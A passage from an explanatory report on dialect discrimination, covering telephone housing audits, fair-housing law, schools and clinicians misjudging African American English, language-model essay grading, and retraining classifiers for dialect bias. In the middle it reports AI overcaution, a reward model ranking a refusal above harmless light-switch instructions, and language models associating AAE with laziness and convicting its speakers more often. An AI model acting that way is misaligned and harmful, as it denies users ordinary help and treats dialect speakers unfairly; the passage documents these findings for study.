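Some police departments also use software that drafts reports from body-camera audio. The program has to summarise what people said as well as transcribe it, which adds another chance for error. The report could be wrong even if the transcript is correct. The Philadelphia reporters sometimes typed every word accurately and still misunderstood the sentence, and an officer who made the same mistake would not notice it in the draft.

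## What did housing audits find about dialect on the telephone?

Telephone audits have found that some landlords turn away callers who sound Black or Hispanic, especially in white neighbourhoods. In the best-known audit, one man secured viewings at 70 percent of the listings in an almost entirely white town when he used SAE, and at 29 percent when he used AAE. Misunderstanding can't easily explain such results, which suggest linguistic profiling, or inferring a person's race or class from speech and treating the person differently because of it. However, an analysis of national data found no significant racial difference in who got appointments by telephone.

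### One caller, three dialects

The linguist John Baugh, who is African American, once telephoned estate agents near Stanford University in what he calls his "professional" English. All of them seemed eager to show him houses, according to WashU's *Linguistic profiling*. When he arrived in person, most welcomed him, but four told him the properties were no longer available.

Baugh grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles and speaks AAE, Chicano English and SAE. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes how he used all three to call landlords who had advertised apartments in and around San Francisco. He called each landlord once in each dialect, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart, with a different name and return number for each dialect. Every call began, "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you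 have advertised in the paper." The last three columns show how often he got an appointment.

| Area | White residents | Calls per dialect | SAE | AAE | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 118 | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 211 | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 310 | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 263 | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
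| Woodside | 94.7% | 87 | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

(Purnell and colleagues label the call numbers as totals, but the percentages work only if Baugh made that many calls in each dialect, or nearly 3,000 altogether.)

Pooling the five areas would give success rates of 67 percent for SAE and 60 percent for AAE, but this 7-point gap would obscure large local differences. SAE's success rate was 41 points higher than AAE's in Woodside and 22 points lower in East Palo Alto.

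Using one speaker removed differences between voices, but it also made the result depend on one person's performance. Baugh knew what the experiment was testing and could have unintentionally sounded less keen in some calls. Purnell and colleagues also treat a 50 percent success rate as chance, but there is no reason to assume that an unbiased landlord would agree to half of all viewing requests, so Baugh's calls in Standard American English are the better baseline.

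The opening sentence contains no AAE grammar, so landlords at first heard only a difference in pronunciation. Text filters, by contrast, process spelling, vocabulary and grammar but receive no audio.

### What listeners infer from "hello"

To check whether Baugh's dialects were caricatures, the researchers asked 421 Stanford students to identify the race and sex of Baugh and 20 other speakers from a single sentence. The students identified his AAE voice as an African American man's 84 percent of the time, his Chicano English voice as a Hispanic man's 91 percent of the time and his SAE voice as a white man's 86 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time.

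The researchers then cut the word "hello", which lasted about 0.4 seconds, from Baugh's recordings. Fifty white students at the University of Delaware each heard 120 of these clips and had to name the dialect.

| Dialect Baugh used | Heard as AAE | Heard as Chicano English | Heard as SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| Chicano English | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| SAE | 10% | 2% | 88% |

Overall, the students were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But they mistook AAE for SAE almost as often as they recognised it. A single word was usually enough to identify Baugh's Chicano English, while AAE took closer to a full sentence. Purnell and colleagues suggest this may be why Chicano English got the fewest appointments in four of the five areas. Landlords may have recognised it more often without being more prejudiced against Hispanic callers.

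The researchers measured the clips and found four acoustic differences between the dialects. One was the length of the first syllable, which averaged 115 milliseconds in AAE and 90 in SAE. None of the four separated all three dialects. They compared 28 measurements, so one or two would probably have reached statistical significance by chance.

### Race, sex and class in Philadelphia

Baugh's audit could not separate a Black accent from AAE grammar. Massey and Lundy (2001), in *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, came closer by comparing three ways of speaking. White students used middle-class English, while Black students used either standard grammar with a Black accent or AAE. The researchers expected rental agents to hear the first of these Black speech styles as middle class and the second as lower class.

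The students made 474 calls about 79 rental units in and around Philadelphia in March and April 1999, or six calls per unit, enough for a man and a woman using each kind of speech. Almost half the callers first reached voicemail, and they left at least three messages before giving up. An agent could therefore screen callers without lying to them, by not returning their messages.

Black callers were less likely than white callers to reach an agent or be told a unit was available, according to Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals*. AAE speakers had less access than Black callers who used standard grammar, and women had less than men. A woman using AAE had to make two calls for every one a white man made, and agents quoted her application fees that averaged $32 more.

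Agents also raised credit history as a possible problem more often with some callers than with others:

| Caller | Agent raised credit |
|---|---|
| White man | 3% |
| White woman | 5% |
| Black man, either way of speaking | 10% |
| Black woman, standard grammar | 21% |
| Black woman, AAE | 23% |

Among callers who sounded Black, AAE grammar made almost no difference on this measure. Race and sex mattered far more. Grammar had a clearer effect on access, so the audit is evidence that callers were penalized for dialect as well as race, though not on every outcome.

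Penn Today reports that Black women were about 16 times as likely as white men to have credit mentioned, but the percentages work out to seven or eight times. Even that ratio is unstable, because 3 percent of at most 79 men is about two people. Different students made the calls, so their voices varied in more than dialect.

### Later audits and contrary results

Profiling occurs in home insurance as well as rentals. Squires and Chadwick (2006), in *Linguistic Profiling*, analysed matched tests in which fair-housing organisations had people telephone insurance agents. The agents could generally tell the caller's race, and this affected the service they gave.

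Kelly Wright, a linguist from Knoxville, Tennessee, who describes herself as a mixed-race Black woman, reused Baugh's one-speaker design. She called 90 rental listings in three Knoxville neighbourhoods using AAE, Southern American English and mainstream American English. Her nonstandard voices did significantly better in neighbourhoods where the residents matched the group each voice suggested, much as Baugh's AAE voice had in East Palo Alto.

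Wright also had listeners rate the three voices. They rated the mainstream voice most positively overall, though the Southern voice equalled or came close to it in several categories, according to the University of Michigan's *It's Good to Hear Your Voice*. They found the AAE voice pleasant but the least trustworthy, attractive and confident. Wright says in that interview that listeners can accurately identify a protected group from voice alone. Her own raters did not identify the speaker's race accurately or consistently, but they formed three distinct impressions of her character. A landlord could likewise reject a caller for sounding untrustworthy without consciously deciding what race the caller was.

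The main contrary evidence comes from a US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) study in which white, Black and Hispanic testers with equal qualifications asked about the same advertised homes in 20 metropolitan areas. Bavan (2007), in *Does Housing Discrimination Exist Based on the "Color" of an Individual's Voice?*, used this study and found that testers who had to telephone first had a predicted chance of about 97 percent of getting an appointment, whatever their race.

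HUD's contractor had not chosen the testers for how they spoke, so many of the Black testers may have sounded like SAE speakers. Bavan also counted only the final outcome of repeated calls, so a tester who got through on the fourth attempt counted the same as one who got through on the first. This would hide the extra effort that Massey and Lundy measured. Even so, the national sample makes it unlikely that gaps as wide as Woodside's are typical for Black callers in general.

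For the *Linguistic Profiling Investigative Report 2017* (2017), investigators recorded eight people asking for an apartment and had the public guess each speaker's race and sex. They wanted at least 100 responses and 70 percent correct identification before using a voice in the calls to landlords. Choosing such voices makes profiling easier to detect, but the results then apply only to people whose race and sex are easy to identify by voice.

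Results may also differ between countries. In *Patterns of othering minority groups in telephone gatekeeping encounters*, Baumgarten, Du Bois and Gill found little overt discrimination when callers with various accents and ethnic names telephoned estate agents in Sheffield, England, but they found subtler differences when they analysed the conversations more closely.

### Understanding a caller and rejecting them anyway

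Landlords who said an apartment had gone had probably understood the caller's request, whereas the court reporters in Philadelphia got sentences wrong. SAE calls did worse in East Palo Alto than anywhere else, and landlords there can hardly have struggled to understand SAE. Difficulty understanding a dialect therefore seems unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though Woodside landlords might have been less used to AAE than those in East Palo Alto and found it harder to follow.

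Agents' remarks to callers are further evidence of profiling. Massey reports in an account for PRB (2000), a population research organisation, that Black women in the class heard remarks hinting at promiscuity, drug use and welfare. Massey told The Daily Pennsylvanian, a student newspaper, that AAE in a woman's voice probably triggers stereotypes of "welfare mothers" (*Prof looks at housing access*, 2001). Black people can hold such stereotypes too. The same article describes a study by Anita Henderson in which both Black and white listeners rated speakers they took to be Black as less intelligent.

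AI systems show both kinds of failure, misunderstanding a dialect and profiling its speakers. Annotators misunderstood AAE when they took *his ass* for an insult, and a reward model in effect made the same mistake when it ranked a refusal above instructions for a light switch. The language models that linked AAE with laziness and convicted its speakers more often came closer to profiling. A toxicity classifier can give AAE words high weights without inferring who wrote them, although its training labels may reflect annotators' guesses about the writers.

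Misunderstanding AAE and discriminating against its speakers call for different remedies. More AAE in the training data may help a model interpret habitual *be*, just as a course may help a court reporter. It would not necessarily weaken the model's association between AAE and low-status jobs. Nor would a grammar course address discrimination by a landlord who already understands the caller.

### How audits became legal evidence

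In a paired test, two people with equivalent finances and needs, usually one white and one from a minority group, ask about the same home. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* (Baugh, 2023) recounts how fair-housing groups first sent testers in person and later added telephone calls. Researchers audit filters in a similar way, using matched pairs of texts instead of people.

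The second tester supplies evidence that a rejected applicant usually lacks. Under the usual test for intentional discrimination, applicants must show that they belong to a protected group, that they applied and qualified, that the landlord rejected them and that the home then stayed on the market. A caller who hears "it's already rented" cannot tell whether that is true. If a white tester calls an hour later and gets a viewing, that is evidence that the home was still available.

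Sun Journal's *Does black have a sound?* describes the case of a Black man in St. Louis who suspected an apartment complex of putting him off. His white friend called, soon heard that there was space, and got a call back from a manager within an hour. The local equal housing council ran its own tests, found similar results and filed a complaint with the state human rights commission. The manager's lawyer denied discrimination.

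Testers can also sue on their own behalf. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information about vacancies even though she never intended to rent. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 gives people a right to truthful information about available housing, so receiving false information was itself an injury. A white tester who had received correct information could not sue on that ground. The court also let a fair-housing group sue over the resources it had spent countering the landlord's practices, but it read that part of the ruling narrowly in a 2024 case about abortion medication. Landlords may settle fair-housing testing lawsuits by paying damages and accepting staff training or further testing. Researchers who audit AI filters for dialect bias generally have no comparable right to sue over what they find.

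Intentional discrimination is harder to prove when the landlord has only heard the caller's voice, because the landlord must have known, or believed they knew, the caller's race or national origin. Purnell and colleagues describe two administrative rulings that differed on this point. In *HUD v. Ross* (1994), the judge found that two women's accents had clearly revealed to the landlord that they were Hispanic. In *HUD v. Cox* (1991), the judge listened to a Black man testify and could hear only that he came from Brooklyn. Wright maintains that the law recognises discrimination only when the parties meet in person. The Ross ruling counts against so broad a claim, but the landlord's knowledge is still not easy to prove.

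### Has testing reduced discrimination?

Nobody has shown that discrimination by dialect on the telephone has fallen. Housing discrimination in general fell between HUD's national studies of 1989 and 2000, which used similar methods. Agents consistently favoured the white tester over the Black one in 26.4 percent of rental tests in 1989 and 21.6 percent in 2000. In tests of home sales, the figure fell from 29.0 to 17.0 percent. Hispanic buyers also fared better, but Hispanic renters faced about as much discrimination as before.

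These shares overstate systematic discrimination, because an agent may treat two visitors differently by chance. Analysts therefore also calculate

net measure = (share of tests favouring the white tester) − (share favouring the minority tester),

which Bavan describes as a lower bound. Neither measure can show why discrimination declined. Congress strengthened the law in 1988, and attitudes may have changed for reasons unrelated to testing. The testers also visited in person, so the figures reveal nothing about trends in telephone profiling. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers could warn randomly chosen agencies that testers would be calling, and later audit both these and the agencies they had not warned.

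Discrimination was still common decades after testing began. In tests in Greater Boston in 2018 and 2019, white testers seeking market-rate apartments arranged viewings 80 percent of the time and Black testers 48 percent, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Black Renters Face Rampant Discrimination in Greater Boston, Study Finds*. In a much larger experiment described by J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, researchers sent property managers 25,428 inquiries that signalled race by name. Response rates were 5.6 percentage points lower for names that suggested a Black renter and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names. These inquiries involved no speech, so race can affect access to housing even when dialect plays no part.

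### Disparate impact and federal funding in 2025 and 2026

American housing law also covers some unintentional discrimination. Under disparate-impact liability, a policy can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. They matter most where intent is impossible to prove. For example, if a landlord's automated phone line often failed to understand AAE, nobody at the company would have inferred the caller's race.

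In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that by September 2026 the administration was moving to eliminate a "50-year-old legal standard", evidently disparate impact. Fourteen state attorneys general responded with guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. An executive order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of a statute, so private claims remain possible, but people bringing them can expect less help from federal agencies.

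The administration also tried to redirect the federal grants that help pay for testing. On 26 August 2026, US District Judge Myong Joun blocked a HUD plan to move money away from more than 100 non-profit groups (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*). The judge ruled that HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for changing a decades-old programme. HUD could still try again with a fuller justification.

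The dispute had already led some fair-housing groups to close temporarily and most to cut back services, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The Alliance (NFHA) has a stake in the matter because it represents many of the groups that receive the grants. It reports that these groups and the Department of Justice handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13 percent from 24,001 in 2024, and argues that the fall does not mean less discrimination. Groups with less money to take complaints and send out testers will find fewer violations.

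## How have schools misjudged dialect speakers, and what helped?

Teachers and examiners have counted AAE features as reading or writing errors, and clinicians have mistaken them for signs of a language disorder. On a state writing exam in Georgia, graders were far more likely to fail good essays containing AAE features than the same essays with other kinds of error. Several remedies have shown promise, but most trials measured how well students learned to use or read SAE. Few tested whether teachers and examiners could learn to judge AAE more fairly.

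### When a correct answer counts as wrong

A child who reads *He walks to school* aloud as "He walk to school" may have read the sentence correctly and said it in AAE, whose speakers often leave the *-s* off such verbs. A child who says "He works to school" has misread a word. A teacher who treats both as misreadings may drill the first child on something the child already knows.

A child who reads *passed* as "pass" may be dropping a final consonant, as AAE speakers often do, or may not have noticed the ending. The linguist William Labov told these apart with sentences such as *When I passed by, I read the posters*. A child who says "pass" but pronounces *read* as "red" has understood that the sentence is about the past.

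Tests for language disorders can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose a clinician shows a child a picture and says, "This girl likes to paint. Every day she…" The expected answer is "paints". A fluent AAE speaker may say "paint", which is correct in AAE, and lose the point. Clinicians test verb endings because children with language disorders often omit them.

*Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* shows how badly such an item could mislead. Among children with no disorder, AAE speakers added the *-s* to verbs for habitual actions 36 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for speakers of Southern White English. If every child answered each item at their group's average rate, a test with five items of this kind and a pass mark of four would pass about 6 percent of the AAE speakers and 90 percent of the Southern White English speakers.

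Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and miss a child who needs help because they attribute every departure from SAE to dialect. *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students* gives the example *They run jump*, which breaks the rules of both AAE and standard written English because it lacks "and". A fair test, like a fair filter, has to keep both errors low.

### The Ann Arbor decision

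In July 1977, fifteen Black children from a public housing project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sued over their education at Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School, where about 80 percent of the pupils were white. They asked the court to stop the school board from labelling them handicapped until they had new tests, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *Bias Suit Injunction Denied*. Judge Charles Joiner refused, and he also dismissed their claims about poverty and cultural deprivation. Their remaining claim was that their dialect was covered by a 1974 federal law requiring schools to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers".

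Eleven children, all of whom had had difficulty learning to read, remained in *Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School Children v. Ann Arbor School District* by the time of the ruling (Joiner, 1979). They asked only for effective teaching in how to read standard English, not for lessons in AAE.

Joiner found that the teachers and children understood each other. The children mostly spoke SAE at school, and their testimony contained only traces of AAE, although recordings showed that they used it among themselves. The teachers had given the children a great deal of extra help, but said they treated them like all the others and did not take their home dialect into account when teaching reading. Experts testified that children who feel ashamed of how they speak may withdraw from reading lessons. Joiner concluded that AAE became a barrier when teachers ignored it, though it was not one in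 itself. He ruled that the board had broken the law by failing to help its teachers learn about the dialect.

The evidence about cause was weaker than this conclusion suggests. Joiner found only that the board's failure "may be one of the causes" of the children's difficulties, alongside absences, learning disabilities and emotional problems. There was no direct evidence that any teacher had treated AAE as inferior. The ruling also did not decide whether the school had mistaken dialect for disability, because Joiner held that the school's classification procedures had followed the law and were not at issue.

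His opinion also repeated some common beliefs about AAE. It described much of the dialect's grammar as simpler than standard English grammar, although habitual *be* marks a distinction that SAE verbs do not.

Joiner gave the board 30 days to propose a plan. The board offered the school's staff at least 20 hours of instruction in AAE and how to teach its speakers, followed by three or four one-hour seminars. Teachers would learn to tell a "dialect shift" from a "decoding mistake" when a child read aloud. A language specialist would also work at the school full time for a year.

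Joiner ruled on 24 August 1979 that the plan complied with the law, but he required one addition. The board had proposed to evaluate the training through session summaries, staff questionnaires and classroom visits. None of these would show whether the children read any better, so he told the board to report changes in their reading skills as well. He rejected most of the families' other requests, including a veto over the choice of an outside expert, because he considered them matters of educational policy.

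The order covered only one school, and other courts did not have to follow the decision. But the decision established that a law about language barriers could protect speakers of an English dialect.

### The Oakland resolution

On 18 December 1996, the school board in Oakland, California, passed a resolution recognising "Ebonics" as the primary language of many of its African American students. African American students made up 53 percent of the district's 52,300 students, Education Week (1997) reported. The resolution called for teaching Ebonics speakers in that language and suggested that some might qualify for state and federal money for bilingual education.

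The Oakland school board's Ebonics resolution, reprinted in Education Week's *Full Text of 'Ebonics' Resolution Adopted by Oakland Board* (1997), directed the superintendent to improve students' "English-language acquisition and application skills". But many people thought the schools would teach Ebonics instead of English, and officials complained that critics were reading the resolution too literally.

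The critics had some grounds, because a policy of instruction in students' "primary language" can reasonably sound like a plan to replace English. They also objected to the request for bilingual funding, and the US education secretary, Richard Riley, said federal bilingual money could not be used for speakers of Black English. Many linguists who supported the teaching plan still regarded AAE as a dialect of English. The most damaging passage described African language systems as "genetically based". The board's defenders explained that this referred to the historical descent of languages, but many readers took it as a claim about biology.

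After hours of argument, the Oakland school board unanimously adopted a revised version of its Ebonics resolution on 15 January 1997 (Schnaiberg, 1997, *Oakland Board Revises 'Ebonics' Resolution*). The new text dropped some disputed statements but kept the aim of helping students master standard English. It also kept the claim that Ebonics was not "merely" a dialect of English, according to the magazine Diverse.

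Much of the argument was about what to call AAE. The name mattered mainly for funding and prestige and has little bearing on how to teach AAE speakers, since a teacher can compare *she work* with *she works* whether or not they belong to separate languages.

### How graders reacted to AAE features

The clearest experiment on graders used an exam that students in Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their degrees. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, took a failing, a passing and a high-scoring essay from earlier years and corrected the surface errors. They then made three versions of each essay, each with eight errors or features they considered typical of a different group: AAE writers, people learning English as a second language (ESL), or SAE writers.

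The exam's administrator slipped the nine versions into the normal online marking, so the graders did not know they were in a study. The three versions of each essay were in the same handwriting. After removing repeat ratings by the same person, Johnson and VanBrackle had 358 ratings.

They compared the versions using odds ratios. The odds of failing are the share of graders who fail an essay divided by the share who pass it, and an odds ratio of 2 means one version's odds are twice another's.

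| Essay | Odds of failing, AAE version compared with ESL version | Odds of failing, AAE version compared with SAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.2 | About 2.1 |
| Middling | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Strong | 4.2 | 9.1 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the AAE and SAE versions of the weak essay, which Johnson and VanBrackle do not list among their significant results. (The 2.1 follows from their other ratios for these essays, since 15.6 / 7.5 is about 2.1.)

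Johnson and VanBrackle describe the strong essay with AAE features as 9.1 times as likely to fail, but 9.1 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 10 percent of graders failed the SAE version, odds 9.1 times as high would mean that about 50 percent failed the AAE version, which is five times the rate.

The exam's rules could make the gap larger. Each essay had three graders, and a student passed if at least two of them approved. If *p* is the chance that any one grader fails an essay, and the graders decide independently, the chance that the student fails is

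3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The student fails about 3 percent of the time when *p* is 10 percent, and half the time when *p* is 50 percent. A panel protects students from one harsh grader, but not from a reaction that many graders share.

The comparison with SAE errors is not entirely fair, because some errors were more noticeable than others. In the strong essay, most of the SAE errors were misspellings and misplaced punctuation, while the AAE version included *hisself* and *he don't want to live*. One of the "errors" in the middling SAE essay was a sentence that ended in a preposition. Johnson and VanBrackle reply that each essay had eight errors and about 45 ratings, but more ratings can't make the errors equally noticeable. The comparison with ESL errors is stronger evidence, because many of those were grammatical too, such as *how disciplined are you* for "how disciplined you are".

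Some of the AAE features were also doubtful. Johnson and VanBrackle counted *study's* for "studies" as an AAE feature, but writers of any dialect might make that spelling mistake. They also changed "There are many reasons" to *There be many reasons*, which does not describe anything habitual. The graders were therefore reacting partly to an imitation of AAE. The study still shows that graders could be much harsher on one set of surface errors than another, even though they had been told to judge each essay as a whole.

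Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that graders excused ESL writers as learners but saw AAE writers as native speakers who had been careless. They did not interview the graders, so this explanation is a guess.

### Language models as graders

Schools can now have language models grade students' answers, and the results depend on the subject. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 394 written answers from students, most of them in the southern United States. Each answer contained one of four dialect features, including habitual *be* and negative concord. The researchers replaced that feature with its standard equivalent and had the model score both versions from 0 to 4.

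| Instructions to GPT-4o | Original answers | One feature standardised |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Told not to penalise AAE | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Standardising the feature made no significant difference to scores under either set of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention dialect, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a penalty of 0.13 points to an advantage of 0.09, so a large penalty for a single feature is unlikely. But many of the standardised answers still contained other AAE features or spelling mistakes, so the study could not measure the penalty for writing in AAE throughout.

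At least one correction also changed the mathematics. A student had written that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", meaning that nobody could pay more than $12, but in the standardised version anyone could. The Philadelphia court reporters made the same kind of error, but this one became part of the data for an experiment on dialect.

When GPT-4o was told not to penalise AAE, its scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones. Siedahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that instructions can reduce bias. But the new instructions also lowered the requirement for full marks from "complete explanation or justification" to complete and correct work, which could explain much of the increase.

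Grading essays may be riskier than grading mathematics, because graders can legitimately take language into account. Siedahmed and colleagues describe work by Ocumpaugh and others in which GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human graders but still penalised AAE features in essays. Explaining the dialect to the model reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) found that two models gave lower marks to essays with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, even when told not to. The effects ranged from medium to very large (*d* from 0.64 to 4.25). Jadhav did not test AAE, so these results show only that instructions not to penalise language can fail.

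Studies of race have found smaller differences. For *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT score about 5,200 school essays. Most gaps between racial groups were small. The largest was between Black and Asian or Pacific Islander students (*d* of 0.71), and human graders had also scored the Asian or Pacific Islander group higher. ChatGPT bunched its scores near the middle and never gave the top mark of 6, which would shrink the gaps between groups even if it were bad at recognising good writing. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) found that the gap between white and Black students was slightly wider in automated scores than in human graders' scores.

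Neither study measured dialect, and many Black students write exam essays in SAE. Both studies compared the software with human graders, whose judgments may be biased. A model trained to agree with graders like those in Georgia could learn their penalty for AAE, just as toxicity classifiers learned one from annotators who misread the dialect.

### Teaching the contrast between dialects

In contrastive analysis, a teacher sets AAE and SAE forms side by side and has students translate between them. Students learn that *my brother friends* follows an AAE pattern and that SAE uses a different one. Traditional correction marks the missing *'s* as a mistake without explaining why a student keeps leaving it out.

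Hanni Taylor compared contrastive analysis with traditional teaching among African American students at Aurora University in Illinois and reported the results in a 1989 book. Students taught with contrastive analysis reduced their use of African American English features in standard English writing by 59 percent, while those taught traditionally increased theirs by 8.5 percent. The trial was small and took place at one university. Taylor counted dialect features, so the figures don't show whether the students' arguments, reading or grades improved.

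Better evidence comes from two randomised trials that Lakeisha Johnson, Nicole Terry, Carol Connor and Shurita Thomas-Tate published in 2017. The children were in second to fourth grade (roughly ages seven to ten) and used nonstandard dialects. Some received "dialect awareness" lessons, which contrasted the English they used at home with the English expected at school and discussed when to use each. Others learned to edit sentences into standard English without that explanation, or had their usual classes. Children who received the dialect-awareness lessons improved most at using standard forms where a task called for them.

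Both groups practised standard forms, but the dialect-awareness pupils improved more than the editing pupils, which supports teaching the contrast between dialect and standard forms. The trial does not show that children read poorly because they speak a dialect, and *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students* says that using one does not in itself lead to literacy difficulties.

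### Dialect readers

Some of the Ann Arbor experts suggested that children begin reading in AAE and then move on to standard English. One of the witnesses, Gary Simpkins, had helped write a set of books called *Bridge* on this principle. Students read stories first in AAE, then in a form between the two varieties, and finally in standard English.

In 1981, Gary and Charlesetta Simpkins reported a trial of *Bridge* with 540 students in grades 7 to 12, of whom 417 used the books and 123 had their usual reading lessons. Over four months, the *Bridge* students gained an average of 6.2 months on a reading test, compared with 1.6 months for the others. An average student should gain about four months in that time, so the *Bridge* group exceeded the expected pace while the comparison group fell further behind.

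The trial can't show that AAE text caused the improvement. The stories also drew on Black culture and may have interested the students more than their usual books. The people who evaluated the programme also had a stake in it. In another study from the 1970s, Herbert Simons and Kenneth Johnson found that Black second- and third-graders read dialect texts no better than standard ones. Both results could be right, because Simons and Johnson tested younger children in a single reading session, while the trial gave teenagers a four-month course.

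The publisher dropped *Bridge* after some parents and teachers objected to AAE in schoolbooks. Anyone reviving the approach would need to persuade parents and run a better trial, for example by giving one group the same stories in SAE only.

### Language tests that allow for dialect

One way test designers have tried to stop dialect from looking like a disorder is to avoid the features on which dialects differ. Harry Seymour, Thomas Roeper and Jill de Villiers did this in the Diagnostic Evaluation of Language Variation (DELV), a set of tests published in the 2000s. The screening version has one part that identifies whether a child uses a nonstandard variety and another that looks for signs of a disorder. The diagnostic tasks include questions such as *Who is eating what?*, which a child has to answer by pairing people with foods, a skill that speakers of any dialect should learn.

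The other approach keeps verb endings in the test but changes the scoring. *Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* uses "strategic scoring", which gives credit for nonstandard forms such as *they was* but still counts how often a child leaves out a grammatical marker. Clinicians can then compare the child with other speakers of the same dialect. Accepting every form that AAE allows would avoid penalizing a healthy child who says "Every day she paint", but it could also miss a child who omits endings because of a disorder.

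Such scores are useful when children are compared with others who speak the same dialect. AAE-speaking children with no disorder produced *was* as a helping verb 92 percent of the time, because AAE speakers normally keep "to be" in the past tense. So an AAE-speaking child who often leaves out *was* is a better candidate for further testing than one who leaves out the *-s* on "paints". Southern White English speakers need their own standard because they mark most of these forms more often.

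Avoiding disputed features makes a test easier to use with speakers of different dialects, but it discards information about grammar that can reveal a disorder. Scoring those features by dialect keeps the information, but clinicians then need to know the dialect and have suitable norms for it. Filter developers face a similar choice between removing dialect cues and learning to interpret them.

### Should students switch, or should schools change?

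The disagreement about aims is older than the Ann Arbor case. In 1974, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American organisation of writing teachers, adopted a resolution affirming "the students' right to their own patterns and varieties of language" and stating that teachers needed training to respect it. In its supporting statement, the organisation still accepted that students who wanted to write in the standard variety would have to learn its forms.

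Georgia's exam prompted the same argument. Johnson and VanBrackle report that in 1974, 37 percent of students at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4 percent across the university system. Critics argued that the exam required Black students to change dialects when few white students had to. Charles Nash, an African American administrator who helped to create the exam, replied that its purpose was to find weaknesses and correct them, and that "it would be far more racist not to do that". The pass rates don't show which side was right, because they reflect differences in schooling as well as any bias in the marking.

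Supporters of teaching students to switch between dialects can cite trials by Taylor and by Johnson, Terry and their colleagues, which show that children can learn to do this without being shamed. The skill is also useful outside school. In Massey and Lundy's housing audit, Black callers who used standard grammar got further with landlords than those who did not. Johnson and VanBrackle criticise the graders, but they warn that a "right" to one's dialect will not stop employers and exams from penalising it.

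April Baker-Bell, an education scholar who taught and studied Black students in Detroit, argues in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) that when schools teach code-switching, they accept racist judgments of Black speech and ask Black children to adapt to them. She wants schools to teach the history and rules of Black Language and examine why people look down on it. Her work also helped popularise the name "White Mainstream English" for SAE. Mire and colleagues adopted the term in their study of reward models because it draws attention to how people treat white Americans' usage as neutral.

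The housing audit also supports her side, because those callers still had less access than white callers. In the Georgia experiment, graders failed far fewer of the essays with ESL errors, which shows that they can be lenient about nonstandard English. If they can excuse a learner's missing article, they could presumably learn to excuse a missing *-s*.

There is less direct evidence that institutions can learn to judge differently. The best comes from Sap and colleagues' annotation experiment, where workers rated AAE tweets less harshly when given information about dialect and hints about harmless words. The effect on a teacher marking hundreds of essays could be smaller.

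The two aims are compatible in a classroom, and Joiner's order combined them by training teachers to understand AAE so that children could learn to read standard English. They conflict when a grader or filter has to judge text written in AAE. Teaching students to switch to SAE, like converting users' text to SAE before moderation, doesn't change the standard the grader or filter applies. Training graders does change it, but only for the graders who are trained. An exam board could compare these approaches by randomly assigning some students to dialect-awareness lessons and some graders to training in AAE, then counting how many good essays each group of graders failed.

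## Which repairs to filters and reward models have been tested?

Researchers have tried to repair harm classifiers by changing their training data, training objective, input and instructions. Adding more dialect text to the training data has produced the largest improvement, though the main experiment used machine-generated dialect for both training and testing. Training classifiers to ignore dialect has produced modest, unreliable gains. All these experiments involved classifiers or chat models, so they don't show whether the same repairs would work on the reward models that Mire and colleagues audited.

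### More dialect in the training data

After auditing filters for image prompts, Kim and colleagues retrained the small language model that NSFW-T is built on. They trained it on 90% of their prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping all six versions of each prompt in the same set. They then varied the share of SAE prompts without changing the total number of prompts.

The prompts form 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties and two labels, harmful and harmless. A classifier trained only on SAE averaged 95 percent accuracy but had 68 percent accuracy on the group it handled worst. Its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11 percentage points, while its detection rates were the same for the dialects as for SAE.

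Kim and colleagues compared three methods of training on data with few dialect prompts. Plain training draws examples at random and minimises the average loss. Balanced sampling also minimises the average loss but draws equally from all 12 groups, so it repeats the few dialect prompts many times. GroupDRO also draws equally from the groups but concentrates on the one with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

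| Share of training prompts in SAE | Plain training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
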